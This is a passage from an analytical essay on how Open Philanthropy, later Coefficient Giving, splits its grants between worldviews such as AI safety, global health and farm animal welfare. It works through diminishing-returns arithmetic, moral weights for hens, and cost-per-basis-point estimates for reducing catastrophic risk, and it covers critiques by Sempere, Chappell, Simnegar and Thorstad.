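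Karnofsky's assumption that ten times the money does twice the good implies a best possible split if it holds at every level of spending, though he didn't calculate it. Let a worldview of value *v* with a budget *m* achieve *v* × *m*^*p* units of good. Then 10^*p* = 2, so *p* is about 0.301. The split is best when the last dollar does equal good in every worldview, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar. The last dollar achieves *p* × *v* × *m*^(*p* − 1), which is equal across worldviews when each budget is proportional to *v*^(1/(1 − *p*)), or about *v*^1.431.

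For the favourite, 5^1.431 is 10, so it should get ten dollars for every dollar that goes to each of the other nine. That is 10/19 of the budget, or about 53%. This split achieves 15.7 units. The even spread is 11% worse, so a funder that can't tell which worldview is best doesn't lose much by treating them equally.

Giving everything to the favourite does more good than an even spread only if 2*v* is greater than *v* + 9, which means the favourite must be more than nine times as good as each of the others. Even then, the best split always leaves a little for the others, because under this formula the first dollars spent on any cause do an unrealistically large amount of good. If the favourite is 100 times as good as each of the others, it should get about 99% of the money.

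These results depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. The table keeps the favourite five times as good as the others and changes only what ten times the money can achieve. An even spread always achieves 14 units.

| Ten times the money achieves | Everything on the favourite | Best split | Favourite's share in the best split | Favourite must be this many times better for concentrating to beat an even spread |
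|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 10 units | 15.7 units | 53% | 9 |
| 3 times as much | 15 units | 18.0 units | 71% | 4.5 |
| 4 times as much | 20 units | 21.2 units | 86% | 3 |
| 5 times as much | 25 units | 25.3 units | 96% | 2.25 |
| 10 times as much | 50 units | 50 units | 100% | 1 |

Concentrating the money achieves more than spreading it evenly if ten times the money achieves more than 2.8 times as much. Karnofsky's own figure was two, which he called a rough way of putting an intuition into numbers, and it could easily be off by that much. *How Should a Large Donor Prioritize Cause Areas*, an early critique, considered the argument from diminishing returns and rejected it because the best causes seemed far from the point where it would apply.

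The evidence since then mostly favours this critic, at least for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's commitments to the cause are on course to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If returns diminished as steeply as Karnofsky guessed, six times the money would do only about 70% more good. The staff who asked their best grantees to request bigger budgets presumably expect more than that. Karnofsky may still have been right about 2016, when the field had few researchers and even fewer organisations. A growing field can use more money before returns fall, so AI safety's share can increase under the same rule.

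In his footnotes, Karnofsky also considers what happens if the funder has made mistakes. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another nothing, and nobody knows which. An even spread is certain to include the valuable one and achieves at least 1,008 units. Concentrating on the apparent favourite achieves 208 on average, because it has only a one in ten chance of picking the valuable one.

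This argument for spreading depends entirely on diminishing returns. If ten times the money achieved ten times as much, concentrating would yield 1,040 units on average and spreading about 1,011. A funder that cares only about the average gains from spreading because the first dollars in each cause do the most good, not because spreading hedges against uncertainty.

### Moral views without a common unit

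The arithmetic works only if a funder can measure every kind of good in the same unit. In its 2018 plan for dividing its capital, Open Philanthropy explained why it doubted that funders can do this.

Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a person matters as much as 100 chickens or as much as a million. If the funder measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth either a hundredth or a millionth of a person, which averages to about 1/200. A grant that helps 300 chickens then does more good than a similar grant that helps one person. If the funder measures everything in chickens instead, a person is worth either 100 or 1,000,000 of them, which averages to 500,050, and the grant for one person does far more good. Changing the unit reverses the ranking even though the funder's beliefs stay the same, and there is no clear principle for choosing the unit.

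Some people favour health charities because they distrust calculations built on guesses. A funder can't fairly use such a calculation to test their view, because relying on it assumes the view is wrong.

Both problems arise for AI safety. Much of the long-termist case depends on how good it is to create future people who would otherwise never exist. Karnofsky's intuitions were against giving much weight to creating them, but he saw a chance of "easily over 10%" that he would eventually decide that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would suggest. In a single calculation, a 10% chance of a trillion is worth 100 billion, so long-termist causes would rank above almost any others despite his doubts. Open Philanthropy called this method the "default approach" and expected it to put nearly everything into long-termist causes. It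 avoided this by refusing to use a common unit.

The plan also included the *outlier opportunities principle*, which holds that a funder should do an extraordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards when this means giving up only an ordinary amount by another's. Suppose Open Philanthropy could fund a rare-disease treatment that is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as its usual health grants but, given some estimate of what a hen is worth, less than half as cost-effective as its usual grants for hens. A funder with one common measure would turn the treatment down, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

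The principle is hard to apply because nobody has defined "extraordinary". Open Philanthropy suggested that the first money spent on behalf of a worldview might often qualify, since it pays for staff and the very best grants, but did not name an amount. If so, the principle justifies a small programme in every cause but is little help in deciding how to divide the rest.

### The 2018 plan

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had enough money to make every grant it thought strong enough, so it hardly needed a formula for dividing money between causes. It roughly compared grants with cash transfers and asked for "very strong" opportunities in most causes, but accepted "reasonably strong" ones in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected. It expected to give much more in later years and wanted a more systematic method before then.

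The plan was to divide its capital into separate pools, which it called buckets, and to run each by the standards of one worldview. It named three main worldviews:

- The *long-termist* view judges a grant by how far it improves the chances of a good long-run future.
- The *near-termist, human-centric* view judges a grant by how much it helps people over a shorter period, such as the next 50 years.
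- The *near-termist, animal-inclusive* view covers a similar period but gives animals significant moral weight.

A long-termist grant would have to do more good per dollar than the last dollar the long-termist pool expected to spend, but it would not have to compete with bed nets for funding.

Open Philanthropy considered giving each worldview an equal amount but called this "blunt and unprincipled". It wanted to give more to worldviews it found more credible and to those with more at stake if they were right. It imagined the worldviews as people who could make deals. For example, the long-termist might receive extra money if the risk of civilization collapsing within 100 years turned out to be unexpectedly high, and give some up if it was low. Open Philanthropy planned to have staff fill in their own estimates and discuss the differences, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final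 decision.

It expected to recommend that long-termist pools receive at least 50% of all available capital. This was close to the 53% in the ten-worldview example only by coincidence, because the plan compared three main worldviews and didn't use the formula. If returns diminished as steeply as Karnofsky assumed, it would be best to give one of three worldviews half the money when that worldview was only about 1.6 times as good as each of the others. The plan therefore fits his belief that the worldviews were roughly similar in value, but not a belief that AI safety is hundreds of times better than everything else.

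Open Philanthropy planned to give about 10% to what it called "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. This was partly because Karnofsky felt he would not be meeting his own moral standards if he gave almost nothing to proven ways of helping poor people and saved it all for speculative projects such as AI. He also thought he would have instinctively distrusted a funder that did this if he had been less immersed in subjects such as AI risk. Other members of the board worried more about deceiving themselves, since many of their causes had become so ambitious. Karnofsky thought that less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% clearly too much if the funder saw much better opportunities elsewhere.

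The plan also set aside at least $50 million a year for policy work and another $50 million a year for scientific research, mainly to keep expertise and attract other donors. Together, these amounts were about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's average giving of $400 million a year between 2017 and 2023. But some of the reserved money could also serve long-termist aims, as research on pandemics does.

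Open Philanthropy later organised its work into two portfolios, which don't correspond exactly to the three worldviews. The global health and wellbeing portfolio includes farm animal welfare, so it combines the two near-termist worldviews and needs separate budgets for animals and people. An AI safety grant competes most directly with biosecurity and other work on catastrophic risks. It isn't compared directly with malaria prevention, which is in the other portfolio.

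### Why AI safety received less than half

AI safety received about 12% of Open Philanthropy's money from 2017 to 2023, far below the 50% in the plan. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the funder broke its promise.

The 50% was a share of capital, to be spent over decades, while the 12% is a share of the grants made over seven years. Suppose a funder has $10 billion and assigns half of it to long-termist work. If the funder spends 3% of the long-termist pool in a year and 8% of the rest, long-termist grants come to $150 million out of $550 million, or 27%. Long-termist work still has its share of the capital, but most of that money is being saved. In 2018 Open Philanthropy thought its giving might not peak for another ten years or more, and it could save the money in any pool when it couldn't find good enough grants, which were particularly hard to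 find in AI safety.

Long-termist work also covers more than AI safety. The plan mentioned biosecurity, preventing wars between major powers, improving how governments make important decisions, and supporting effective altruism itself. According to *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (Simnegar, 2023), AI received a majority of the long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021. But if long-termist work received half of all spending and AI received 60% of that half, AI would still receive only 30% of the total.

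Open Philanthropy also preferred to stay in existing causes and adjust their budgets gradually, because specialist staff can plan better when they know next year's budget. This kept money in causes it had chosen before it made AI a priority, such as criminal justice reform. Donors other than Good Ventures also reduced AI's share, because they often earmarked their money for a particular cause.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these explains, because the organisation hasn't published how much capital each pool holds. A low share in 2019 might mean that the organisation was saving the long-termist pool's money for later, or that the pool had received less than the plan suggested.

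By 2025 the gap had mostly closed. Moore estimates that about half of Coefficient Giving's money went to catastrophic risks that year, with AI safety alone receiving up to 35% of the total. If spending elsewhere stays level, the commitments announced so far for 2026 imply about 52% for catastrophic risks, including 42% for AI safety.

The share for GiveWell has moved much further from the plan, rising from a little over 10% to about 42% when Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. The 2018 plan allowed for a rise like this, because half of the money for straightforward charity was a flexible pool that could be spent quickly in an unusually good year. Coefficient Giving hasn't said whether it still keeps such a pool. Either way, one year's grants are a poor guide to how a funder weighs its worldviews.

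### Whether fixed budgets waste money

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) argues that a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year will miss chances to do more good for every cause. Suppose that in the first year the last $1 million for health saves 200 lives, while the last $1 million for AI safety buys one unit of risk reduction. In the second year, health has fewer good grants and the last $1 million saves 100 lives, while AI safety has better ones and the last $1 million buys three units. If the funder moves $1 million from AI safety to health in the first year and moves it back in the second, it saves 100 more lives and gains two more units of risk reduction than it would with a fixed split.

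Sempere considers letting the worldviews trade, but dislikes the idea because the terms would depend on who negotiates better. He would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values progress in each cause and use the same exchange rate everywhere. He admits that the necessary estimates don't yet exist, especially for long-termist work, but thinks a foundation with billions of dollars could develop better ones for less than $10 million.

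Open Philanthropy's plan already partly addresses Sempere's criticism. In the example, AI safety could save its own $1 million until the second year and health could spend $1 million early, so both would make the same gains without trading. Sempere is right about fixed yearly budgets, and Open Philanthropy's preference for stable budgets makes his criticism more relevant. But it applies much less to pools of capital that can choose when to spend. The plan also allowed for deals between worldviews. Sempere says he has little insight into how Open Philanthropy works and that its system is probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises.

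### Whether the worldviews justify the split

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy chose the wrong worldviews. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, he says that the human-centric, near-termist view has weak foundations. He argues that a funder that wants to reduce suffering soon has no good reason to ignore animals, and one that wants to help people in general has no good reason to ignore future people. Without a better justification for this view, health charities would lose money to farm animal welfare and AI safety.

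Chappell proposes dividing the money between pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in what humanity can do, and long shots with very large potential benefits. Health charities would count as reliable growth because healthy people go on to work, learn and help others, so the benefits are fairly dependable even over the long run. AI safety would be a long shot. The important question would be how far to trust speculative estimates, and he thinks it is much more reasonable to be uncertain about this than about whether only people alive today matter.

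Readers of Chappell's post doubted that his justification would lead to the same grants. A funder trying to increase human capacity might spend more on education, or choose to save the people likely to contribute most. One reader said many donors fund health because they think saving a life is good in itself, and see any wider benefits as a bonus. Another thought that if Tuna and Moskovitz want to spend some of their money on saving lives, Open Philanthropy has no duty to "backsolve a philosophical rationale for that preference". Chappell answered that he was trying to change their beliefs about what to fund.

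The funder has partly conceded the point. Its 2018 plan gave reasons for the GiveWell money besides the human-centric worldview, including trust, personal morality and the danger of self-deception. Berger has also said, in reply to another philosophical critic, that Open Philanthropy worries less about consistency than philosophers do and mainly asks how a criticism would change its spending. That is reasonable for an organisation that has to make grants, but it means that practical motives and the donors' own preferences determine some of the split, and that a better argument about moral philosophy might not change it.

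Chappell's categories may also fit AI safety better than the old ones. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that preventing a catastrophe might benefit people alive today enough to justify some of the work, even without counting future generations. If dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, someone who cares only about the present generation has a strong reason to fund AI safety work. Disagreement over whether to fund AI safety or malaria prevention is then mostly about how much to trust the forecasts and whether the grants will work.

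### How much of the rule is public

Simnegar complained that Open Philanthropy hadn't explained how it split its money between helping people and helping animals, even though it asks others for transparent reasoning. He asked how much more it values a human's welfare than the same amount of welfare in an animal, and what would make it change its priorities. He also argued that diversification doesn't rule out giving most of a pool of money to a controversial cause, since Open Philanthropy had already done this with AI.

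Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, agreed that it had shared little of its thinking on this question. She said that grants for people and grants for farm animals had to meet separate rough standards, and that staff had not focused on comparing the two directly. They weren't sure whether to try to make the last dollar equally useful in both areas. If they decided to try and found large differences, they would probably change the budgets, but only after giving programme staff plenty of notice. She didn't want to publish precise numbers because they were very uncertain and readers might take them too seriously.

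This is a good reason to publish the numbers with wide ranges, but a weaker reason to publish none. Without even a range, outsiders can't tell whether the funder has moral weights that support its split or just chose a split it finds comfortable. Oehlsen's answer suggests that the staff had not settled the question in 2023.

Coefficient Giving published *Worldview Diversification*, a new explanation of the rule, around the time it changed its name in November 2025, as Jeremy Klemin reported in its newsletter. The explanation lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Science now has its own worldview, whereas the 2018 plan funded it mainly for practical reasons. The catastrophic risk worldview covers events that would cause extraordinary harm as well as those that would permanently limit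 humanity's potential, so it no longer depends entirely on caring about the distant future.

The main argument for dividing the budget has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky emphasized expected value and diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving now thinks the most compelling argument is that moral views may have no common scale, though it acknowledges that this is controversial among philosophers. It says it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard.

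Under the old argument, evidence that AI safety could use much more money would be a reason to move money into it from other causes. Under the new one, such evidence may only change how fast the funder spends its AI pool, because it doesn't make the health or animal worldviews any less credible. AI safety could still gain if the funder came to see the worldview behind it as more credible, and Coefficient Giving says it might choose differently if one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

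Coefficient Giving says it has no "precise formula" for balancing worldviews, and it doesn't publish the weight it gives each one. According to a commenter under *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, it used to publish an overview of its grants but now shows only selected ones on the pages of its individual funds. Outsiders can roughly work out the split from its announcements, but they can't check whether it matches the credence the funder gives each worldview.

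## Comparing results across causes

Two organisations' estimates of the value of the same health and policy grants differed by a factor of between about 1.1 and 3. Published estimates of the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction, some based on AI work and others on pathogen work, differ by a factor of up to 20,000. People have still compared the causes directly, but their answers depend less on evidence about particular grants than on how much they think hens matter, whether they count future people, and how far they think money can change the chance of a catastrophe.

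### A dollar for someone earning $50,000

Coefficient Giving measures its health and income grants in one unit, the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy adopted this unit when $50,000 was roughly American GDP per person, according to *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause*. Coefficient Giving assumes that a 1% raise does the same good for everyone. Since 1% is $500 for someone earning $50,000 and $5 for someone earning $500, a dollar does 100 times as much good for the poorer person. Giving cash to people who earn $500 a year would score 100x if delivery cost nothing.

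To put health on the same scale, the funder has to decide what a year of healthy life is worth. Open Philanthropy once valued it at $50,000, so a programme that saved a healthy year for $50 scored 1,000x. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its *funding bar* for global health and wellbeing, the lowest expected good per dollar at which it will make a grant, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, because it expects to have more money later. Coefficient Giving says a grant at the new bar has to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000, or save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, which implies that a healthy year is now valued at $100,000.

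Staff make these estimates before they approve a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) lists $3 million for Concern Worldwide, a charity that treats malnourished children in Somalia. GiveWell expects the money to prevent more than 550 deaths, at about $5,500 each. If each surviving child lives another 55 healthy years, a healthy year costs $100, which just meets the new bar without counting any other benefit.

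Farm animal grants had a separate funding bar in 2023. Staff have relied less on numbers for AI safety grants. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on Open Philanthropy's long-termist research, said that her near-termist colleagues used quantitative estimates far more than the long-termist side did.

### Converting GiveWell's figures

GiveWell's scale is based on the value of giving cash to very poor households. Coefficient Giving treats 9x on that scale as about 2,000x on its own scale, so its new bar is about 4.5x in GiveWell's terms. GiveWell lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x earlier in 2026. On these figures, the weakest grant GiveWell makes is still about a third better than the weakest health grant Coefficient Giving makes. Coefficient Giving expects its extra money for GiveWell to narrow the gap.

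The conversion also has to allow for disagreements about evidence. In 2022 and 2025, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each analysed a sample of the other's grants. GiveWell discounts a trial's results more heavily when the trial took place somewhere unlike where the programme will run, but it counts more side benefits, such as the higher incomes of healthier people. For GiveWell's own grants, these differences nearly cancelled out, and Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 1.11 times GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's grants, the ratio was 1.27 in 2022 and roughly 3 in 2025. Many of those grants pay for policy work or research, where evaluators have to guess the chance of success and how long any success will last.

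Coefficient Giving gives both teams' views equal weight. If it scores one of its own grants at 3 and GiveWell scores it at 1, the average is 2, so Coefficient Giving's score should shrink by a third. A GiveWell grant with scores of 1 and 1.11 averages 1.055. Dividing 1.055 by two-thirds gives 1.58, close to the factor of 1.6 by which Coefficient Giving now raises GiveWell's scores, up from 1.18. Coefficient Giving also now thinks health accounts for 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, up from 50%, and it values health more highly than GiveWell does. Together these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

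This is a useful check because a team with different habits looked at the same grants, though it is not fully independent, since GiveWell's Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's board. Coefficient Giving says nobody should take the estimates literally. It aims to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than the estimates imply because it suspects it favours its own work.

### Hens and bed nets

Campaigns for hens add no healthy years of human life, so a funder needs a way to convert between benefits to hens and benefits to humans. In 2016, Karnofsky worked through the example of campaigns that press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which seemed to spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. He assumed that each hen's life was 25% better for two years, equivalent to half a year of hen life. A dollar therefore bought 100 hen life-years, at $0.01 each. GiveWell estimated that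 the Against Malaria Foundation's bed nets saved a year of human life for about $100, which is 10,000 times the cost of a hen life-year.

The ranking then depends on how many hen life-years are worth one human life-year. The last column below shows the results if the campaigns cost five times as much.

| One human life-year is worth | Good per dollar from hen campaigns compared with bed nets, at $0.01 per hen life-year | The same, at $0.05 per hen life-year |
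|---|---|---|
| 1 hen life-year | 10,000 times as much | 2,000 times as much |
| 100 hen life-years | 100 times as much | 20 times as much |
| 1,000 hen life-years | 10 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 10,000 hen life-years | the same | a fifth as much |
| 100,000 hen life-years | a tenth as much | a fiftieth as much |

The higher cost is realistic. Oehlsen described the figure of 200 hens per dollar as a quick calculation based on the early success of several American campaigns. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had funded many of the best opportunities, and she estimated that the next grant would be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in a later analysis. A fivefold change in cost still matters much less than the choice of moral weight, on which reasonable people differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

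Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, has tried to estimate these weights from evidence about how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be compared with a human's. In one of its models, if hens are sentient, their range is about 29% of a human's on average, though it could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. The chance that they are sentient is around 90%. Together, these figures make a human life-year worth about four hen life-years, and the campaigns come out well ahead. A participant in a *Discussion thread* on animal welfare and global health objected that anyone who values one person above a whole beehive already gives bees a weight about a thousand times lower than Rethink Priorities does.

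### The argument over the animals' share

Simnegar used Rethink Priorities' work in the 2023 post that asked Open Philanthropy to explain its split. The post put hen campaigns at about 1,000 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. On that estimate, the campaigns would still do ten times as much good even if people were given 100 times more weight just for being human. Open Philanthropy was giving animals about 17% of its near-termist money, and Simnegar wanted this share to rise over several years towards a majority. The challenge was fair because Open Philanthropy had paid Rethink Priorities $315,500 for research on moral weights, partly to help it choose between causes.

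Oehlsen replied that the 1,000-fold advantage implied a strange trade, since by her team's calculation it would make improving conditions for 0.85 of a chicken for a year as good as a year of human life. Open Philanthropy estimated that the gap between the next grants for animals and for people was within a factor of ten. It used lower moral weights, based partly on earlier work by Muehlhauser, and assumed a narrower range between an animal's best and worst experiences. It also expected the next dollar to do less good than the average one. Oehlsen was not confident in these assumptions and regarded a factor of ten as within the margin of error.

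A year later Simnegar (2024), in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, asked why Open Philanthropy then gave global health six times as much as animal welfare. Simnegar also noted that Oehlsen had given the size of the gap without saying which cause was ahead, so Open Philanthropy's own estimates might still favour animals. Simnegar is right that an estimate this uncertain can't justify a six-to-one ratio, but it can't justify giving animals the majority either. The actual reason for the split was that Open Philanthropy kept the two budgets separate.

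Some people would give the next grant to animal charities even though they don't accept Rethink Priorities' weights. Simnegar cites one critic who thinks neuron count is a better guide but agrees that animal charities still come out ten times ahead on that measure. Another critic rejects the weights but would still give more to animals because so few donors do.

A commenter on Simnegar's second post made the best argument against moving a very large share of funding to animal welfare. The effect of giving a lobbying group another $100,000 is much harder to predict than the number of bed nets the same money would buy. Small groups often win the easiest victories first, and a bigger campaign may provoke the meat industry into fighting back. The case for funding animal welfare is therefore stronger for the next few million dollars than for half the budget.

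Effects on later generations could also change the comparison. Simnegar argued that economic growth isn't clearly good overall if it leads people to farm more animals, and pointed to a nearly tenfold rise in the number of farmed fish since 1990. One reader found this "pretty chilling" because rich countries would be weighing poor people's growth against a problem that rich countries had mostly created. Simnegar answered that growth was probably still good, and that the sum under debate was too small to affect growth much.

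### What it costs to reduce the risk from AI

Estimating the value of AI safety funding requires the chance of a catastrophe, the fraction of that chance the money can remove, and the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone this century, and $1 billion of safety work removes a hundredth of that risk. The chance falls from 10% to 9.9%, a drop of 10 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point) at $100 million each. With 8 billion people alive, the work saves 8 million lives on average, at $125 each. In 2021, GiveWell estimated that saving a life with bed nets cost $5,000.

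If the chance of catastrophe is 1% instead of 10%, the cost rises to $1,250 a life, which is still cheaper than bed nets. If the same money also removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the cost is $125,000 a life, and bed nets save 25 times as many lives per dollar. The forecaster Eli Lifland arrived at $125 to $1,250 using risk reductions that effective altruists commonly assume. Researchers can survey opinions about the chance of catastrophe, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce it.

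Open Philanthropy had a far more cautious benchmark. In 2021 Cotra said the last dollar it expected to spend on long-termist work would have a cost-effectiveness of roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Her team based this estimate on funding research to speed up the response to new pathogens. They considered it a lower bound on what the money could do and thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time. At $20 billion per basis point, saving one person alive today costs $25,000 on average, five times the figure for bed nets.

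At the other extreme, a commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought work to slow down AI could easily cost $1 million per basis point, or $1.25 per life, which is 20,000 times cheaper than Open Philanthropy's benchmark. Papers comparing AI safety with preparations for surviving a global disaster fell in between, with a median of about $250 million per basis point for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety, or roughly $310 per life.

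The same commenter noticed that beliefs about AI also affect the estimates for health. If GiveWell counts a life saved as about 40 extra years, but AI kills everyone in five, then each life saved by bed nets gains only an eighth as many years. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and close would therefore value AI safety more and bed nets less.

A favourable cost-benefit study may not show that AI safety is a better use of grant money than bed nets. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) reports in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) that economist Charles Jones estimated the United States should spend 1–8% of its GDP each year on reducing AI risk. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. A programme that saves one for $10,000 would pass their cost-benefit test, even though it costs 100 times Coefficient Giving's standard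 of $100. One reader objected that the same money would save far more lives through global health. Another pointed out that the summary left out how much risk each dollar removes.

### Future people and Thorstad's objections

Counting future people can change these results greatly. Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average.

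In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the task is harder than this calculation suggests. Bostrom's reduction applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century to about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%. Work today might lower the risk for this century and perhaps the next few, but it can do little about a danger a million years away.

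Thorstad also objects that people who avoid one catastrophe may die in another. He reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. The original authors assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise survive for a million years, and one of their models gave a cost of $18–50 per life-year. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from all causes each century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000–100,000. GiveWell's charities save a life-year for about $100.

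Thorstad's remaining objection is that there may be fewer future people to protect, because standard population models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion. The paper later appeared in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024).

His numbers are for biological threats. Under the model above, these have no more than about a one in 7,000 chance of ending humanity in a century. People often assign an AI catastrophe a chance hundreds of times higher. The table applies the same reasoning to AI, starting from the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point. It assumes that money reduces the risk only in this century, and that 10 billion people are alive in every century humanity survives. At a 20% risk per century, avoiding extinction now gains about five centuries of human life on average, rather than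 10,000.

| Who counts | Life-years lost in a catastrophe | Cost per life-year at $20 billion per basis point | Cost per life-year at $250 million per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, 40 years each | 320 billion | $625 | $8 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk every century | 5 trillion | $40 | $0.50 |
| Future people too, with a 1% risk every century | 100 trillion | $2 | $0.03 |
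| Future people too, with no other risk for a million years | 10,000 trillion | $0.02 | under $0.01 |

With Thorstad's correction and a 20% risk per century, counting future people multiplies the value of AI safety work by about 16, rather than by more than 30,000. AI safety still costs less than $100 per life-year in that row. It is less cost-effective than bed nets only if a donor both ignores future people and accepts Open Philanthropy's cautious benchmark, or if a basis point costs much more than these estimates suggest.

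Defenders of work on extinction risk reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity survives the next century or so, it might settle other planets or learn to control its most dangerous technologies, and the risk might fall to nearly zero. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside. A 1% chance of a million safe years is worth 100 trillion life-years, as much as the table's third row. The math is correct, but the huge number again depends on a small probability that nobody can test. Karnofsky refused to set Open Philanthropy's budget on the basis of such arguments alone.

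Disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe affects every row. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments that AI threatens human survival and says that doubts about them may make causes like poverty and global health relatively more attractive. For someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000, eliminating the risk would lower it by only a tenth of a basis point.

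### One model for all three causes

In 2023 Rethink Priorities compared bed nets, animal welfare campaigns and projects to reduce extinction risk in a single model. The model converts benefits to animals into healthy years of human life. It counts only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, so the result doesn't depend on the distant future. The extinction-risk projects were hypothetical, cost $100 million each and were not specific to AI.

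| Project | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Campaigns for hens, with weights close to Rethink Priorities' own | 1,132 |
| Risk project that probably helps, about 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
| Risk project that probably helps, about 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 188 |
| Campaigns for hens, with a hen's range at 1–4% of a human's | 73 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 |
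| Risk project that probably does nothing, about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |

The project in the third row has a 90% chance of changing the risk and, if it does, a 90% chance of reducing it. It does about ten times as much good as bed nets. The project in the last row has only a 20% chance of changing the risk and, if it does, a 45% chance of increasing it. Open Philanthropy's benchmark of $20 billion per basis point equals 0.05 basis points per $1 billion, which is lower than the figure for every project in the model.

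Even at low weights, the hen campaigns beat bed nets by a factor of about four. At weights close to Rethink Priorities' own, the factor is about 59, far below Simnegar's 1,000. The model included some decline in the campaigns' success since the early years. Oehlsen therefore had good reason to doubt Simnegar's figure, though 59 is still well above the factor of ten she described.

Rethink Priorities treated two projects as roughly equal unless one did at least ten times as much good as the other, because many of the inputs were guesses. It also assumed that returns don't diminish, so readers can use the table to help decide where to put the next dollars, but not how to divide a billion dollars.

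The ranking changes again if a funder especially dislikes wasting money or doing harm. As that aversion grows, a risk project with a 45% chance of backfiring soon becomes worse than doing nothing, while one that is 90% likely to help keeps its value if the aversion is mild. Risk projects look better if the funder instead gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes for the world. A funder therefore has to decide which kind of caution to apply. The dispute over the OpenAI grant suggests that the chance of backfiring deserves particular attention in AI safety.

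Donors can also test their own assumptions with Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament tool, which the organization's chief executive, Marcus Davis, says lets them compare projects under almost any set of worldviews. He says the organization's research supports funders with budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. Rethink Priorities has ties to some of the causes it compares, because Open Philanthropy was one of its clients and donors and it has helped several AI safety groups with administration. But it publishes its assumptions, and anyone who disagrees with them can change them and see how the results change.

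### What the grants have achieved

Coefficient Giving says its funding for GiveWell's recommendations has saved over 100,000 lives. It had committed more than $1 billion to them, so the average is roughly $10,000 per life saved, about twice GiveWell's 2021 figure. The comparison is rough because some of the money had not yet reached anyone and some paid for benefits other than survival, such as less anaemia.

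Nobody can identify the children who would otherwise have died, so GiveWell estimates their number. It applies the fall in deaths measured in trials to the number of people a programme reaches, with deductions for differences between the trial and the programme. Coefficient Giving attributes the total to GiveWell's estimates, while Berger states the same number as fact in the 2025 letter. This claim still has the best outside support of those made for the three causes. Researchers outside both organisations have tested many of the treatments in randomised trials, and Coefficient Giving's review of GiveWell's grants produced similar estimates.

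Berger claims that grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, mostly by winning commitments from companies. He expects another 10 billion to benefit over the next ten years if the reforms last. Outsiders can check whether a company made a pledge and, with more effort, whether it kept it, but it is harder to check how much the animals' lives improved. The total also counts large and small improvements equally, and the letter doesn't break it down by species or type of reform.

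The calculation used for the original grants also works for these two totals. If each human life saved adds 40 years, 100,000 lives make 4 million life-years. If each of the 3 billion animals gained as much as Karnofsky supposed for a hen, they gained the equivalent of 1.5 billion hen life-years. The two achievements are equal if one human life-year is worth 375 hen life-years. Better records would make both totals more accurate, but wouldn't help determine whether 375 is too high or too low.

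In AI safety, Coefficient Giving claims to have "jumpstarted the field" and supported important research on alignment, control and governance. Its figures are mainly about people and organisations, such as the share of MATS alumni who work in the field, which MATS itself reported. It gives no estimate of how much its grants have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A prize for a paper or a job offer from an AI company shows that someone other than the funder valued the work. OpenAI's decision to bring in Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence that such work is useful. None of this shows whether a catastrophe has become less likely, and the same grants might have helped AI companies move faster.

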